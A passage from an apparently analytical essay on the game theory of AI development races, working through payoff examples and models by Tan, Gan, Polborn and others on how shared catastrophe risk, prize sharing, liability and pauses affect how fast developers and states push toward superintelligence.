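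A small change to the example shows why a mistaken belief in a rival can be enough to make a developer hurry. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether it has a rival. Without one, it is sure to finish first. It gets 100 if it is Careful and 80 if it is Fast, because a Fast system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Against a Fast rival, it gets 20 if it is Careful and 40 if it is Fast. Fast is therefore better if the developer thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the rival exists. If a Fast system has only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a 3.3% chance of a rival is enough, so even weak evidence of a rival can justify hurrying when the risk seems small.

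However, fear of Germany can't fully explain why the Americans carried on. They tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, while still at war with Japan. They also had the Soviet Union in mind as a potential rival. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team removed a significant part of the world's supply of radium from a German town the night before Soviet forces were due to occupy it. A project that begins as protection against one rival can acquire other purposes, so proof that the original rival has stopped may not end the race.

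### Whose values the technology serves

A developer may also want to win because the winner could decide what a powerful AI system does, whom it obeys and which way of life it protects. Developers can sometimes divide this control. Suppose two developers disagree about two issues and have opposite priorities, with each assigning 70 of its 100 units of value to one issue and 30 to the other. If the winner settles both issues, each developer has an even chance of getting 100 or 0, for an average of 50. If they agree that each will settle the issue it cares about more, each gets 70 whoever wins, so neither gains from finishing first.

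This bargain depends on the winner keeping its word after it has gained enormous power, as a windfall clause does. The bargain also doesn't help if both sides care most about the same issue and want incompatible things. How much each side wants matters too, because a developer that wants the whole future to follow its ideals may accept none of the many possible winners that might satisfy a developer that only wants to rule out tyranny.

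### A race among developers who all want safety

Developers can race even if they share the same values and don't care about credit, status or power. Suppose two of them want only to avoid disaster and would be equally happy with a safe system from either. They can still race if each believes it would handle the technology more safely than its rival.

In the example, a developer's own system is safe if the developer is Careful and has a 20% risk of disaster if the developer is Fast. Suppose each developer also believes that its rival's system has a 60% risk of disaster, whatever the rival chooses. The chance of winning depends on speed as before. Each developer then expects the following chances of a safe outcome.

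| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is Careful** | 70% | 52% |
| **Developer is Fast** | 72% | 60% |

When both are Careful, for example, each developer sees a 50% chance that it wins safely and a 20% chance that its rival does, for a 70% chance of safety overall. If one switches to Fast, its estimate rises to 72%, because it is more likely to beat a rival it considers dangerous. Fast is also better against a Fast rival, so both developers choose it. They end up in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither is selfish, each expecting a 60% chance of safety instead of the 70% it would expect if both were Careful.

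If each developer is right about itself but wrong about its rival, both are perfectly safe when Careful and have a 20% risk when Fast. By racing to prevent an unsafe outcome, they lower the true chance of a safe one from 100% to 80%.

With these chances of winning, Fast is a developer's best choice whatever the rival does if it thinks the rival's risk is more than about 2.7 times the risk of its own Fast system. A developer that puts its own risk at 20% would have to put the rival's above 53%, while at 5% the threshold falls to about 13%. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous, because it makes a developer both underestimate the harm from hurrying and overestimate the benefit of beating the rival.

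One developer, but not both, may be right that its rival is more dangerous. In the table, if the developer that is right goes Fast while its rival stays Careful, a safe outcome becomes two percentage points more likely. That is a reason to race, but the benefit disappears if the rival speeds up in response.

Sharing the profits wouldn't help these developers, because neither is racing for profit. They need good evidence about each other's safety, for instance from inspectors both trust. Inspections could end the race if the distrust is mistaken. If the inspections confirm that one developer is much more dangerous, the safer one still has a reason to stay ahead until the other improves.

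### What developers and governments say they want

Public statements mention most of these prizes. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its work a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. This is close to the belief that produces a race among safety-minded developers. Amodei's warning against letting authoritarian states build AI first adds national security and control over values as prizes.

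OpenAI's list of stakes also includes several prizes, though its claim that competition prevents a concentration of power is an argument for several strong developers rather than a single winner. Kavukcuoglu's "priority zero" remark about Google DeepMind could reflect a desire for profit, credit or status.

Governments talk more openly about dominance. In *Winning the Race*, its AI plan of July 2025, the White House said the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. It expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Countries could share some of those benefits, but not dominance itself.

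These statements are weak evidence of motive. Companies write for investors, recruits and regulators as well as for the public, and governments want to win support for their policies. A company that wants money has good reason to say it wants safety, and people can sincerely believe a flattering account of their own motives. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, but they can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's training delay is consistent with a concern for safety, but also with a wish to attract recruits.

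A better test of a developer's motive is what it would accept in return for slowing down. A developer racing for money should be interested in a share of the profits. One racing because it distrusts its rivals should want to inspect their safety work, and should slow down if that work is as good as its own. If it keeps racing anyway, it probably wants something else as well.

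## A disaster that strikes every developer

Developers racing for different prizes share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would ruin them all. But a shared loss can deter a developer from carelessness less than a loss of the same size that falls on that developer alone, even though the developer would suffer from its own haste in both cases.

In the example with a prize of 100, a disaster has so far left both developers with 0, the same as losing the race. Suppose a disaster also causes a loss of D. The loss is private if only the developer whose system fails loses D, and shared if both developers lose D.

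| Developer's payoff | Private loss | Shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careful against a Careful rival | 50 | 50 |
| Fast against a Careful rival | 64 − 0.16D | 64 − 0.16D |
| Careful against a Fast rival | 20 | 20 − 0.16D |
| Fast against a Fast rival | 40 − 0.1D | 40 − 0.2D |

Against a Careful rival, Careful is the better reply once D is above 87.5, whether the loss is private or shared. Against a Fast rival, D has to be above 200 to deter if the loss is private, but above 500 if it is shared. The shared threshold is higher because a Careful developer with a Fast rival already faces a 16% chance of disaster that it can't avoid, and going Fast raises that by only 4 points, to 20%. If the loss is private, a Careful developer faces no risk, and going Fast adds 10 points.

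A developer also ignores its rival's loss. Going Fast against a Careful rival causes an average loss of 0.16D to each developer, but the Fast one counts only its own loss. Economists call a loss that falls on other people an externality, and it grows with the number of people who would suffer.

In this example, a bad enough disaster still deters developers, because Careful is always the best reply when the harm from the disaster exceeds 500. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no disaster is bad enough to deter developers in a race to AGI.

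### Why ruin can drop out of the calculation

In Tan's model, two developers choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and the system is safe with probability p. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value, and if it isn't, both developers lose D.

- The leader gets (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I.
- The follower gets SpV − (1 − p)D.

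The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better whenever V is above I/(p(1 − 2S)), whatever the size of D.

Suppose V is 100, I is 20, p is 80%, D is 500 and the follower gets no share. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 20 = −40, so a developer with no rival would not deploy. But the follower expects −100, so a developer that believes its rival is about to deploy does better by going first, even though it expects a loss. If D is 5,000, the leader expects −940 and the follower −1,000, so going first is still better by 60.

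Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which a developer would deploy to avoid coming second even though deployment has a negative expected value. The region runs from 25 to 150 when D is 500, and from 25 to 275 when D is 1,000. In this model, a worse disaster doesn't make anyone deploy earlier, but it makes more of the deployments harmful. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached 275 even when D is 500.

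Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describes the same reasoning in a UChicago Harris article (2026). She says a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire survives. Only a state considering a first strike has to weigh the risk of destruction, so more destructive weapons make striking first less attractive. In the race to AGI, a developer that holds back can still be hit by a disaster that another developer causes.

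### When it does not drop out

The cancellation depends on several conditions, and the most important is that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. Tan's comparison leaves out the option in which nobody deploys, which in the example is worth 0 for now, much better than −40. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. A standard argument among economists who study such races supports this. If both developers planned to deploy next year, each would gain by deploying a day sooner, so the plan would unravel. The argument fails if they can bind themselves to wait. In RAND's model, where two players decide beforehand whether to cooperate, mutual restraint is stable if misalignment would be harmful enough.

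The rival's system must also be exactly as dangerous as the developer's own. If a developer thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, a D of 500 adds 50 to its expected gain from going first, and a larger D adds more. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it also drives races among developers who all want safety. By the same formula, a developer that thinks its rival's system is safer has a reason to let the rival win, and this reason also grows with D.

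Finally, the result depends on standing aside not gaining any time for safety research. In Tan's model p rises as that research continues, but he compares leading and following at a single moment. Suppose the rival would need another year, during which p would rise to 90%. With a D of 500, following is now worth −50 instead of −100, and going first is still slightly better at −40. With a D of 1,000, going first is worth −140 and following −100, so the developer waits. The disaster deters the developer from going first whenever D is above 600. When leads last only a few months, the extra safety may be small, but even a small gain can make waiting the better choice if the disaster is large enough.

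The disaster need not be equally bad for every developer. Each developer compares its own two payoffs, so the harm from the disaster cancels out of the comparison as long as a rival's failure would hurt that developer as much as its own failure would.

Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned about extinction. That fits his model, but developers who didn't believe the warnings would have done the same.

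### What private liability changes

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. If an unsafe deployment costs the leader an extra C, the threshold for deploying rises to (I + (1 − p)C)/p when the follower gets no share. In the example where D is 500, a penalty of 500 raises the threshold from 25 to 150, where deployment is worth its risks to the leader, ignoring the penalty. A penalty of 1,000 raises it to 275, where the planner would deploy. Tan calls this the double liability rule because the penalty has to equal the combined loss to both developers.

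Nobody can collect a fine after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty in his formula applies only if a system turns out to be unsafe. The deposit can be smaller than that penalty, because a guaranteed loss of 200 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 1,000. The scheme depends on the certifier, since a developer with a certificate forfeits nothing.

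Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller one would still delay deployment. Enforcement is also a problem, because he has the United States and China in mind and no authority could make either of them pay.

Sharing the prize changes the other side of the comparison. In the example where D is 500, the follower would need about 45% of AGI's value for the threshold to reach the planner's. The share has to be close to half because deployment costs so little compared with the expected loss.

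Tan also doubts that a limited accident would slow the race. If it only convinced developers that D was larger than they had thought, it would change nothing, except that developers who each thought themselves the safest would hurry more. If it convinced them that their systems were unsafe, it would raise the threshold for deploying, but not by much: from 25 to 40 if p fell from 80% to 50%. Tan thinks a limited accident would matter mainly if it led governments to impose liability or developers to share the prize.

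### A hazard that accumulates

In Tan's model, ruin either cancels out or doesn't, whereas Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines how much danger a developer would accept to arrive a month earlier. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. Each devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

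A disaster at any developer ruins them all. Safety knowledge builds up with time, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A developer that goes slowly therefore reaches each level better prepared, but it also spends more months there with a system that might fail. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of preparation is usually larger than the risk from those extra months.

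If there is no disaster, each developer keeps a business worth 1 and the winner gets a further prize of 3. The loser's share is therefore 25%. The contest success function depends on arrival dates:

chance of winning = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) for all developers)

Here T is a developer's arrival date in months and κ (kappa) is the contest's decisiveness. At κ = 0, every developer has the same chance of winning, whenever it arrives. As κ grows, the first to arrive becomes almost certain to win. Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time. Unlike the function that divides a developer's effort by the total, this one depends only on the differences between arrival dates, so if everyone arrived a month earlier, nobody's chances would change.

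Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Lowering H by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%, reduces the chance from 75% to about 73%.

### Three hurdles

Gan defines the hurdle as the smallest cut in hazard that makes another month of delay worthwhile. The following steps give the hurdle for one of three developers who are level.

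1. Waiting a month costs 0.25% of the developer's expected payoff, because it discounts later rewards at that rate.
2. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning by κ × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3 and an expected payoff of 2, that costs another 2.5%.
3. Each developer's system produces a third of the total hazard. If a month's delay by everyone would cut the total by h, a month's delay by one developer cuts it by only h/3.
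4. The developer therefore waits only if h/3 is more than 2.75%, so the racing hurdle is about 8.3%.

If a common rule delayed every developer equally, nobody's chance of winning would change and the full reduction in hazard would count as a benefit of delay, so the hurdle would be the discount rate, 0.25%. If developers decided separately but speed didn't affect the prize, each would compare h/3 with 0.25%, so the hurdle would be 0.75%.

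For N developers with a monthly discount rate r and a prize that makes up a fraction π of the industry's total value, the racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. In the three-developer case, discounting contributes 0.25%, the hazard externality (each developer's neglect of the harm to the others) 0.50%, and the contest 7.5%, for a total of 8.25%. A month of delay must therefore remove 33 times as much danger to be worthwhile for a racing developer as it would under a common rule.

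Each hurdle implies a speed and a risk. The duration in the second row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Who decides, and what they count | Computing power spent on capability research | Duration | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing developers who count the harm to others from their own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
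| Separate developers, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best choice would be to spend 7.7% on research and take 30 months, with a 47% risk. Most of the safety in the bottom row therefore comes from a delay of more than four years. The rule also maximises only the developers' payoffs, leaving out what the public would gain from earlier AI and lose in a disaster, so 69 months isn't necessarily the best pace for society.

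### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that Gan attributes to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed from the model first.

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from removing both the contest and the externality. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%.

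The effects of the contest and the externality multiply. A month's head start is worth 2.75% to a developer, but because the developer counts only a third of the harm that its speed causes, it behaves as if the month were worth three times as much, or 8.25%. Without the contest, the gain would be only 0.25%, and tripling it would still leave little reason to hurry. Without the externality, the gain would stay at 2.75% and would not be tripled. The 7.5% figure for the contest already includes the tripling, so it does not measure the contest's effect separately from the externality's.

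All these numbers describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Nobody has measured the contest's strength, κ, either. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then picks the κ that makes this the equilibrium. At that speed, a month of delay removes 8.3% of hazard. Discounting and the externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the rest. If real developers spent that much on research because they doubted the danger, the fitted model would still attribute their speed to the contest.

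The result depends heavily on κ. If the contest were half as decisive, the developers would take about 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would put everything except the 5% for safety into research, finish in under 15 months and face a risk of 81%.

The contest's share of the reduction also depends on the assumed risk. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed and refits the model, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average. Below a risk of about 12%, no contest is needed to explain the race, because discounting and the externality alone would push developers past the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those figures would give much less reason to blame the contest, although they aren't estimates for a race at full speed.

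### Publishing every finding

If every developer published each capability finding immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of a common rule, even without one. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear, and so would the externality. A developer that keeps its findings private gets the whole benefit of a month saved but counts only a third of the harm. If it publishes them, its extra research brings the shared technology forward by only a third as much. Its benefit then shrinks in the same proportion as the harm it counts, so it weighs benefit against harm as the whole industry would.

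This seems to contradict the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which developers who can see that they are evenly matched take no precautions. But in that model a developer can win by cutting its safety a little. Full publication prevents this because the developer's rivals also get whatever it gains.

Gan treats full publication as a benchmark. A delay before publishing restores part of the head start, developers can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish. The model also leaves out criminals and others who might misuse published findings, so it can't show whether open AI development is safer overall.

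### One developer's restraint and the White House Accord

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to all three. If one developer cuts its research only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule.

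Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a more hopeful version of this result, according to UChicago Harris. When one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times that business, so rivals ignore a small slowdown and respond only to a large one.

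A small delay also lowers a developer's own chance of winning only slightly. Under Gan's contest formula, a six-week delay, which was Anthropic's minimum in November, would lower a developer's chance of winning against two equally matched rivals from 33% to about 31%.

The main joint commitment by American companies says nothing about speed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

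- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. A law requiring the same four layers wouldn't slow the race either, for the same reason.

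Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the race would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if developers didn't respond to the extra safety by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the risk would be about 4%.

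Gan uses these figures to show the limits of audits, but a 21-point reduction is slightly more than one developer achieves by almost stopping. However, the accord, as Gan describes it, doesn't require any particular amount of safety work. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, which makes it less useful to developers who race because they distrust one another's safety. Gan's model leaves out this motive.

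### Do more developers mean more danger?

In the 2013 model, an extra competitor usually makes the race more dangerous. Three later studies of shared disasters differ on whether this is true in general.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that it is, provided that the industry's total resources stay fixed. The effect of extra resources on risk changes at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In Tan's model, a developer can be in that position with only one rival, because Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway.

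An extra developer can still help if it differs from the others. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could improve outcomes in the model, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious.

In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power, and the answer depends on how the hazard changes as developers are added. In the main version, the total hazard at any given speed is the same regardless of the number of developers, so each developer's system accounts for a smaller share of it as more join.

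| Developers | Gain to one developer from arriving a month earlier | Its part of the total hazard | Racing hurdle | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | one half | 5.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | one third | 8.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.7% | one quarter | 10.6% | 81% |

The private gain from speed hardly changes, but developers race harder because each is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard. Gan says that scaling the hazard this way isn't an estimate of how much physical danger a new developer would add.

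In another version, every system carries a fixed hazard of its own. The hurdle then peaks with three developers and falls back to 7.5% with five, the same as with two, so each of five developers has no more reason to hurry than each of two. The total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculates, from one to five, because more systems could fail.

Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion. His players choose how loosely to restrain a technology, and looser restraints make it more powerful. The technology causes a catastrophe beyond an unknown threshold that is the same for every player, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restraints.

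Any player more careful than the most reckless one gains power by relaxing its restraint and adds no danger. Tan's cancellation therefore applies only to these more careful players. They all relax to match the most reckless player, so in equilibrium everyone chooses the same level of restraint, even players who care very little about winning. Polborn writes that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", so the most reckless player has to weigh the full risk of its own death.

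The player who most wants to win alone determines which levels of restraint can be an equilibrium, because that player has the most to gain by showing less restraint than the others. No restraint is always an equilibrium, since care is useless against rivals who take none. Polborn notes that players may be able to settle on the safest equilibrium instead, for instance if they move one after another.

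The next table gives the risk in the safest equilibrium, assuming that risk rises linearly as restraints loosen and that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against surviving but losing the race. Doubling a player's power multiplies its odds of winning by 8 in the first contest, while a lead of 2.3% is enough to double them in the second.

| Players | Moderately decisive contest | Very decisive contest |
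|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Two players are the worst case because a small lead is most likely to change the winner when there is only one rival to beat. Adding players lowers the risk less than Polborn's formula for the equilibrium risk implies. For five players in the very decisive contest, the formula gives a risk of 32%, but it ensures only that no player gains from a tiny deviation. At 32%, a player would gain by making its restraints about 5% looser than everyone else's. The table uses his full condition, which also rules out gains from larger deviations.

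Gan and Polborn disagree because they make different assumptions about how much danger a developer's own haste adds when there are more rivals. In Gan's main version, each developer adds less danger as the field grows, so each has less reason to hold back. In Polborn's model, the player who goes furthest adds as much danger with ten rivals as with one, but its chance of gaining from a small lead falls. Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each system falls between the two, since adding developers beyond three doesn't make haste more attractive, but the dangers add up. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues differs in another way, because a larger field splits the same resources among smaller firms.

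Whether the real risk of disaster grows with the number of developers depends on why AI systems fail. If one undiscovered flaw would defeat every developer's safety methods at the same level of capability, the danger comes from the first developer to reach that level, as in Polborn's model. If each system can fail in its own way, every new developer adds another chance of disaster. Companies that use similar training methods probably share some flaws and not others, so the real situation is likely somewhere between these two cases. Merging developers would then reduce the number of separate chances of disaster, but it might do little to make the remaining developers less hasty.

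Polborn's result also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than the players already in the race. If a third player joins the moderately decisive contest and values winning twice as much as the other two, the risk rises from 6.7% to about 11%, because the original players match the newcomer. A larger field is more likely to include such a player.

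## Whether racing is the best reply to restraint

Polborn's players loosen their restraints to match the most reckless among them. That leaves open whether developers would also slow down to match a rival that held back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who addressed this question at the World Economic Forum in January. A questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he "would prefer that" as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on which game the developers are playing.

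### Three games

If two developers each choose Careful or Fast, four outcomes are possible. Game theorists name the game according to how the players rank these outcomes. The table shows three rankings, with payoffs from variants of the example with a prize of 100.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Fast against Careful (64) | Both Careful (50) | Both Fast (40) | Careful against Fast (20) |
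| Stag hunt, or trust game | Both Careful (80) | Fast against Careful (76) | Both Fast (64) | Careful against Fast (58.4) |
| Chicken | Fast against Careful (64) | Both Careful (50) | Careful against Fast (20) | Both Fast (15) |

The original example is a prisoner's dilemma. The version in which the loser of a safe race gets 60 is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. The race becomes a game of chicken if two Fast developers goad each other into dropping almost every precaution, so that the winner's system fails 70% of the time instead of 20%. Each then gets 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, less than the 20 that a Careful developer gets against a Fast one.

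As in the earlier examples, an agreement to be Careful needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, where Careful is the best reply to Careful. In a stag hunt, each developer needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will keep its word. An inspector with no power to punish could provide it.

In chicken, each developer's best reply is the opposite of what its rival does, so they compete over who yields. A developer that convinces its rival that it can't slow down gets 64, but if both try this, each gets 15. An agreement that both will be Careful still needs enforcement, unlike an agreement about who yields. If a coin toss decides who goes Fast, each gets 42 on average, and neither gains by breaking the deal after the toss.

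### Two states deciding whether to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies this reasoning to two states that could build superintelligence and that each either pause or race. It assumes that a state that pauses never causes a catastrophe, while one that wins by racing causes one 15% of the time. The 15% is a judgment based on differing answers in surveys of AI researchers. Their median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or nearly so.

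As before, the payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss, and −C for a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage. Two more numbers, the capability gap Δ (delta) and the uncertainty σ (sigma), describe the race. A given lead helps less when σ is higher.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. The paper's appendix uses these rules to find how high C must be before a state prefers to pause. The calculation is simplest when the states are level, the winner takes all (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

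1. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5.
2. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) of the time, or about 82%. It expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is about 0.695 − 0.123C.
3. That is less than 0.5 when C is above 1.59. Beyond this point, pausing is the best reply to a pause.
4. Against a racing rival, a state that pauses wins 18% of the time and otherwise bears the rival's risk, so it expects 0.182 − 0.123C. If it races too, it expects 0.425 − 0.15C.
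5. Pausing is better here only when C is above 8.86.

Two states that are level in the race are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.59 and in a stag hunt when it is between 1.59 and 8.86. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the two thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10.

The general formula for the threshold in step 3 is

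C = (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × chance of losing if both make the same choice − 1.

A laggard is more likely to lose, so it needs a larger C before it will pause. The paper uses this formula and its counterpart for step 5 to identify four outcomes, which it calls strategic worlds.

- In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race.
- In Trust, both racing and both pausing are equilibria.
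- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

The next table applies the formulas at three capability gaps, still with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
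| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the frontrunner pauses because it still wins 62% of the time, while racing would add its own risk of catastrophe. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then just under 6%, all of it from the laggard.

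In the Trust world, a higher C also means that each state needs less confidence in the other before it pauses. If evenly matched states put C at 2, each will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that the other will too. At a C of 4, the threshold falls to 31%, because racing against a rival that pauses is much less attractive.

A smaller winner's advantage and greater uncertainty both favour pausing. When the states are level, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Raising σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in its formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the race. The σ result is therefore another case of a less decisive contest weakening the incentive to hurry.

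The states also keep developing superintelligence when they "pause". If both pause, one of them still builds it safely and takes the prize, and a state that pauses while an equally advanced rival races still wins 18% of the time. Their choice is therefore closer to one between careful and careless development than to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025, which the paper sets out to defend. Under a real prohibition, nobody would win the prize for a long time, so pausing would look worse than it does here.

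The 15% figure also represents both the risk from racing and the speed that racing adds. If both rise to 30%, the thresholds for level states move apart, to 0.58 and about 21. A state then finds it easier to pause alongside a pausing rival and much harder to pause alone, so trust matters over a wider range.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is a trust game. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they hold that racing to superintelligence maximises the dangers states most want to avoid, namely war between great powers and loss of control over the technology. On their view, restraint by both sides is therefore the only sound strategy for a rational state, and distrust stands in the way. In terms of the model above, they think C is large compared with W.

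The opposing view is that racing dominates, meaning it is the best choice whatever the rival does. The same paper quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the call for a prohibition.

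This is a good argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the best reply to racing in a stag hunt too. The two games differ only in what a state should do when its rival has stopped, and an announcement by a Chinese company that is still racing can't settle that. To show that racing dominates, one would have to argue that the United States should keep racing even if China stopped.

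There is a serious argument that racing is the best reply to restraint. If the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, a rival's pause would be a chance to get ahead, and a state that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% rather than 15% would take it. In RAND's model, whose title calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is nevertheless stable if misalignment would be harmful enough. So the two sides disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with coming second, and much less about strategy.

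Those questions are about what leaders believe, since a government acts on its own estimate of C. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that this estimate is rising. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier systems. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

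None of this shows how any government weighs catastrophe against defeat. A government can set up a safety institute and still think losing to a rival would be worse than a 15% risk of disaster. The talk of global dominance in the White House plan of July 2025 is at least as strong evidence of a high W as the declarations are of a high C.

### When stopping is final

The two states choose once, so neither can respond to the other, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently wipe out both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the most advanced technology improves. Once both have stopped, a disaster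 can no longer happen, and each firm keeps earning from what it has built.

A firm that keeps developing the technology for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should stop when the rate of disaster reaches the percentage rate at which more technology raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to derive two bounds on how far the technology advances if each firm can immediately see when the other stops and both know the other is rational.

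The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never got started, would stop. The last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from further progress as that monopolist, so it doesn't stop earlier.

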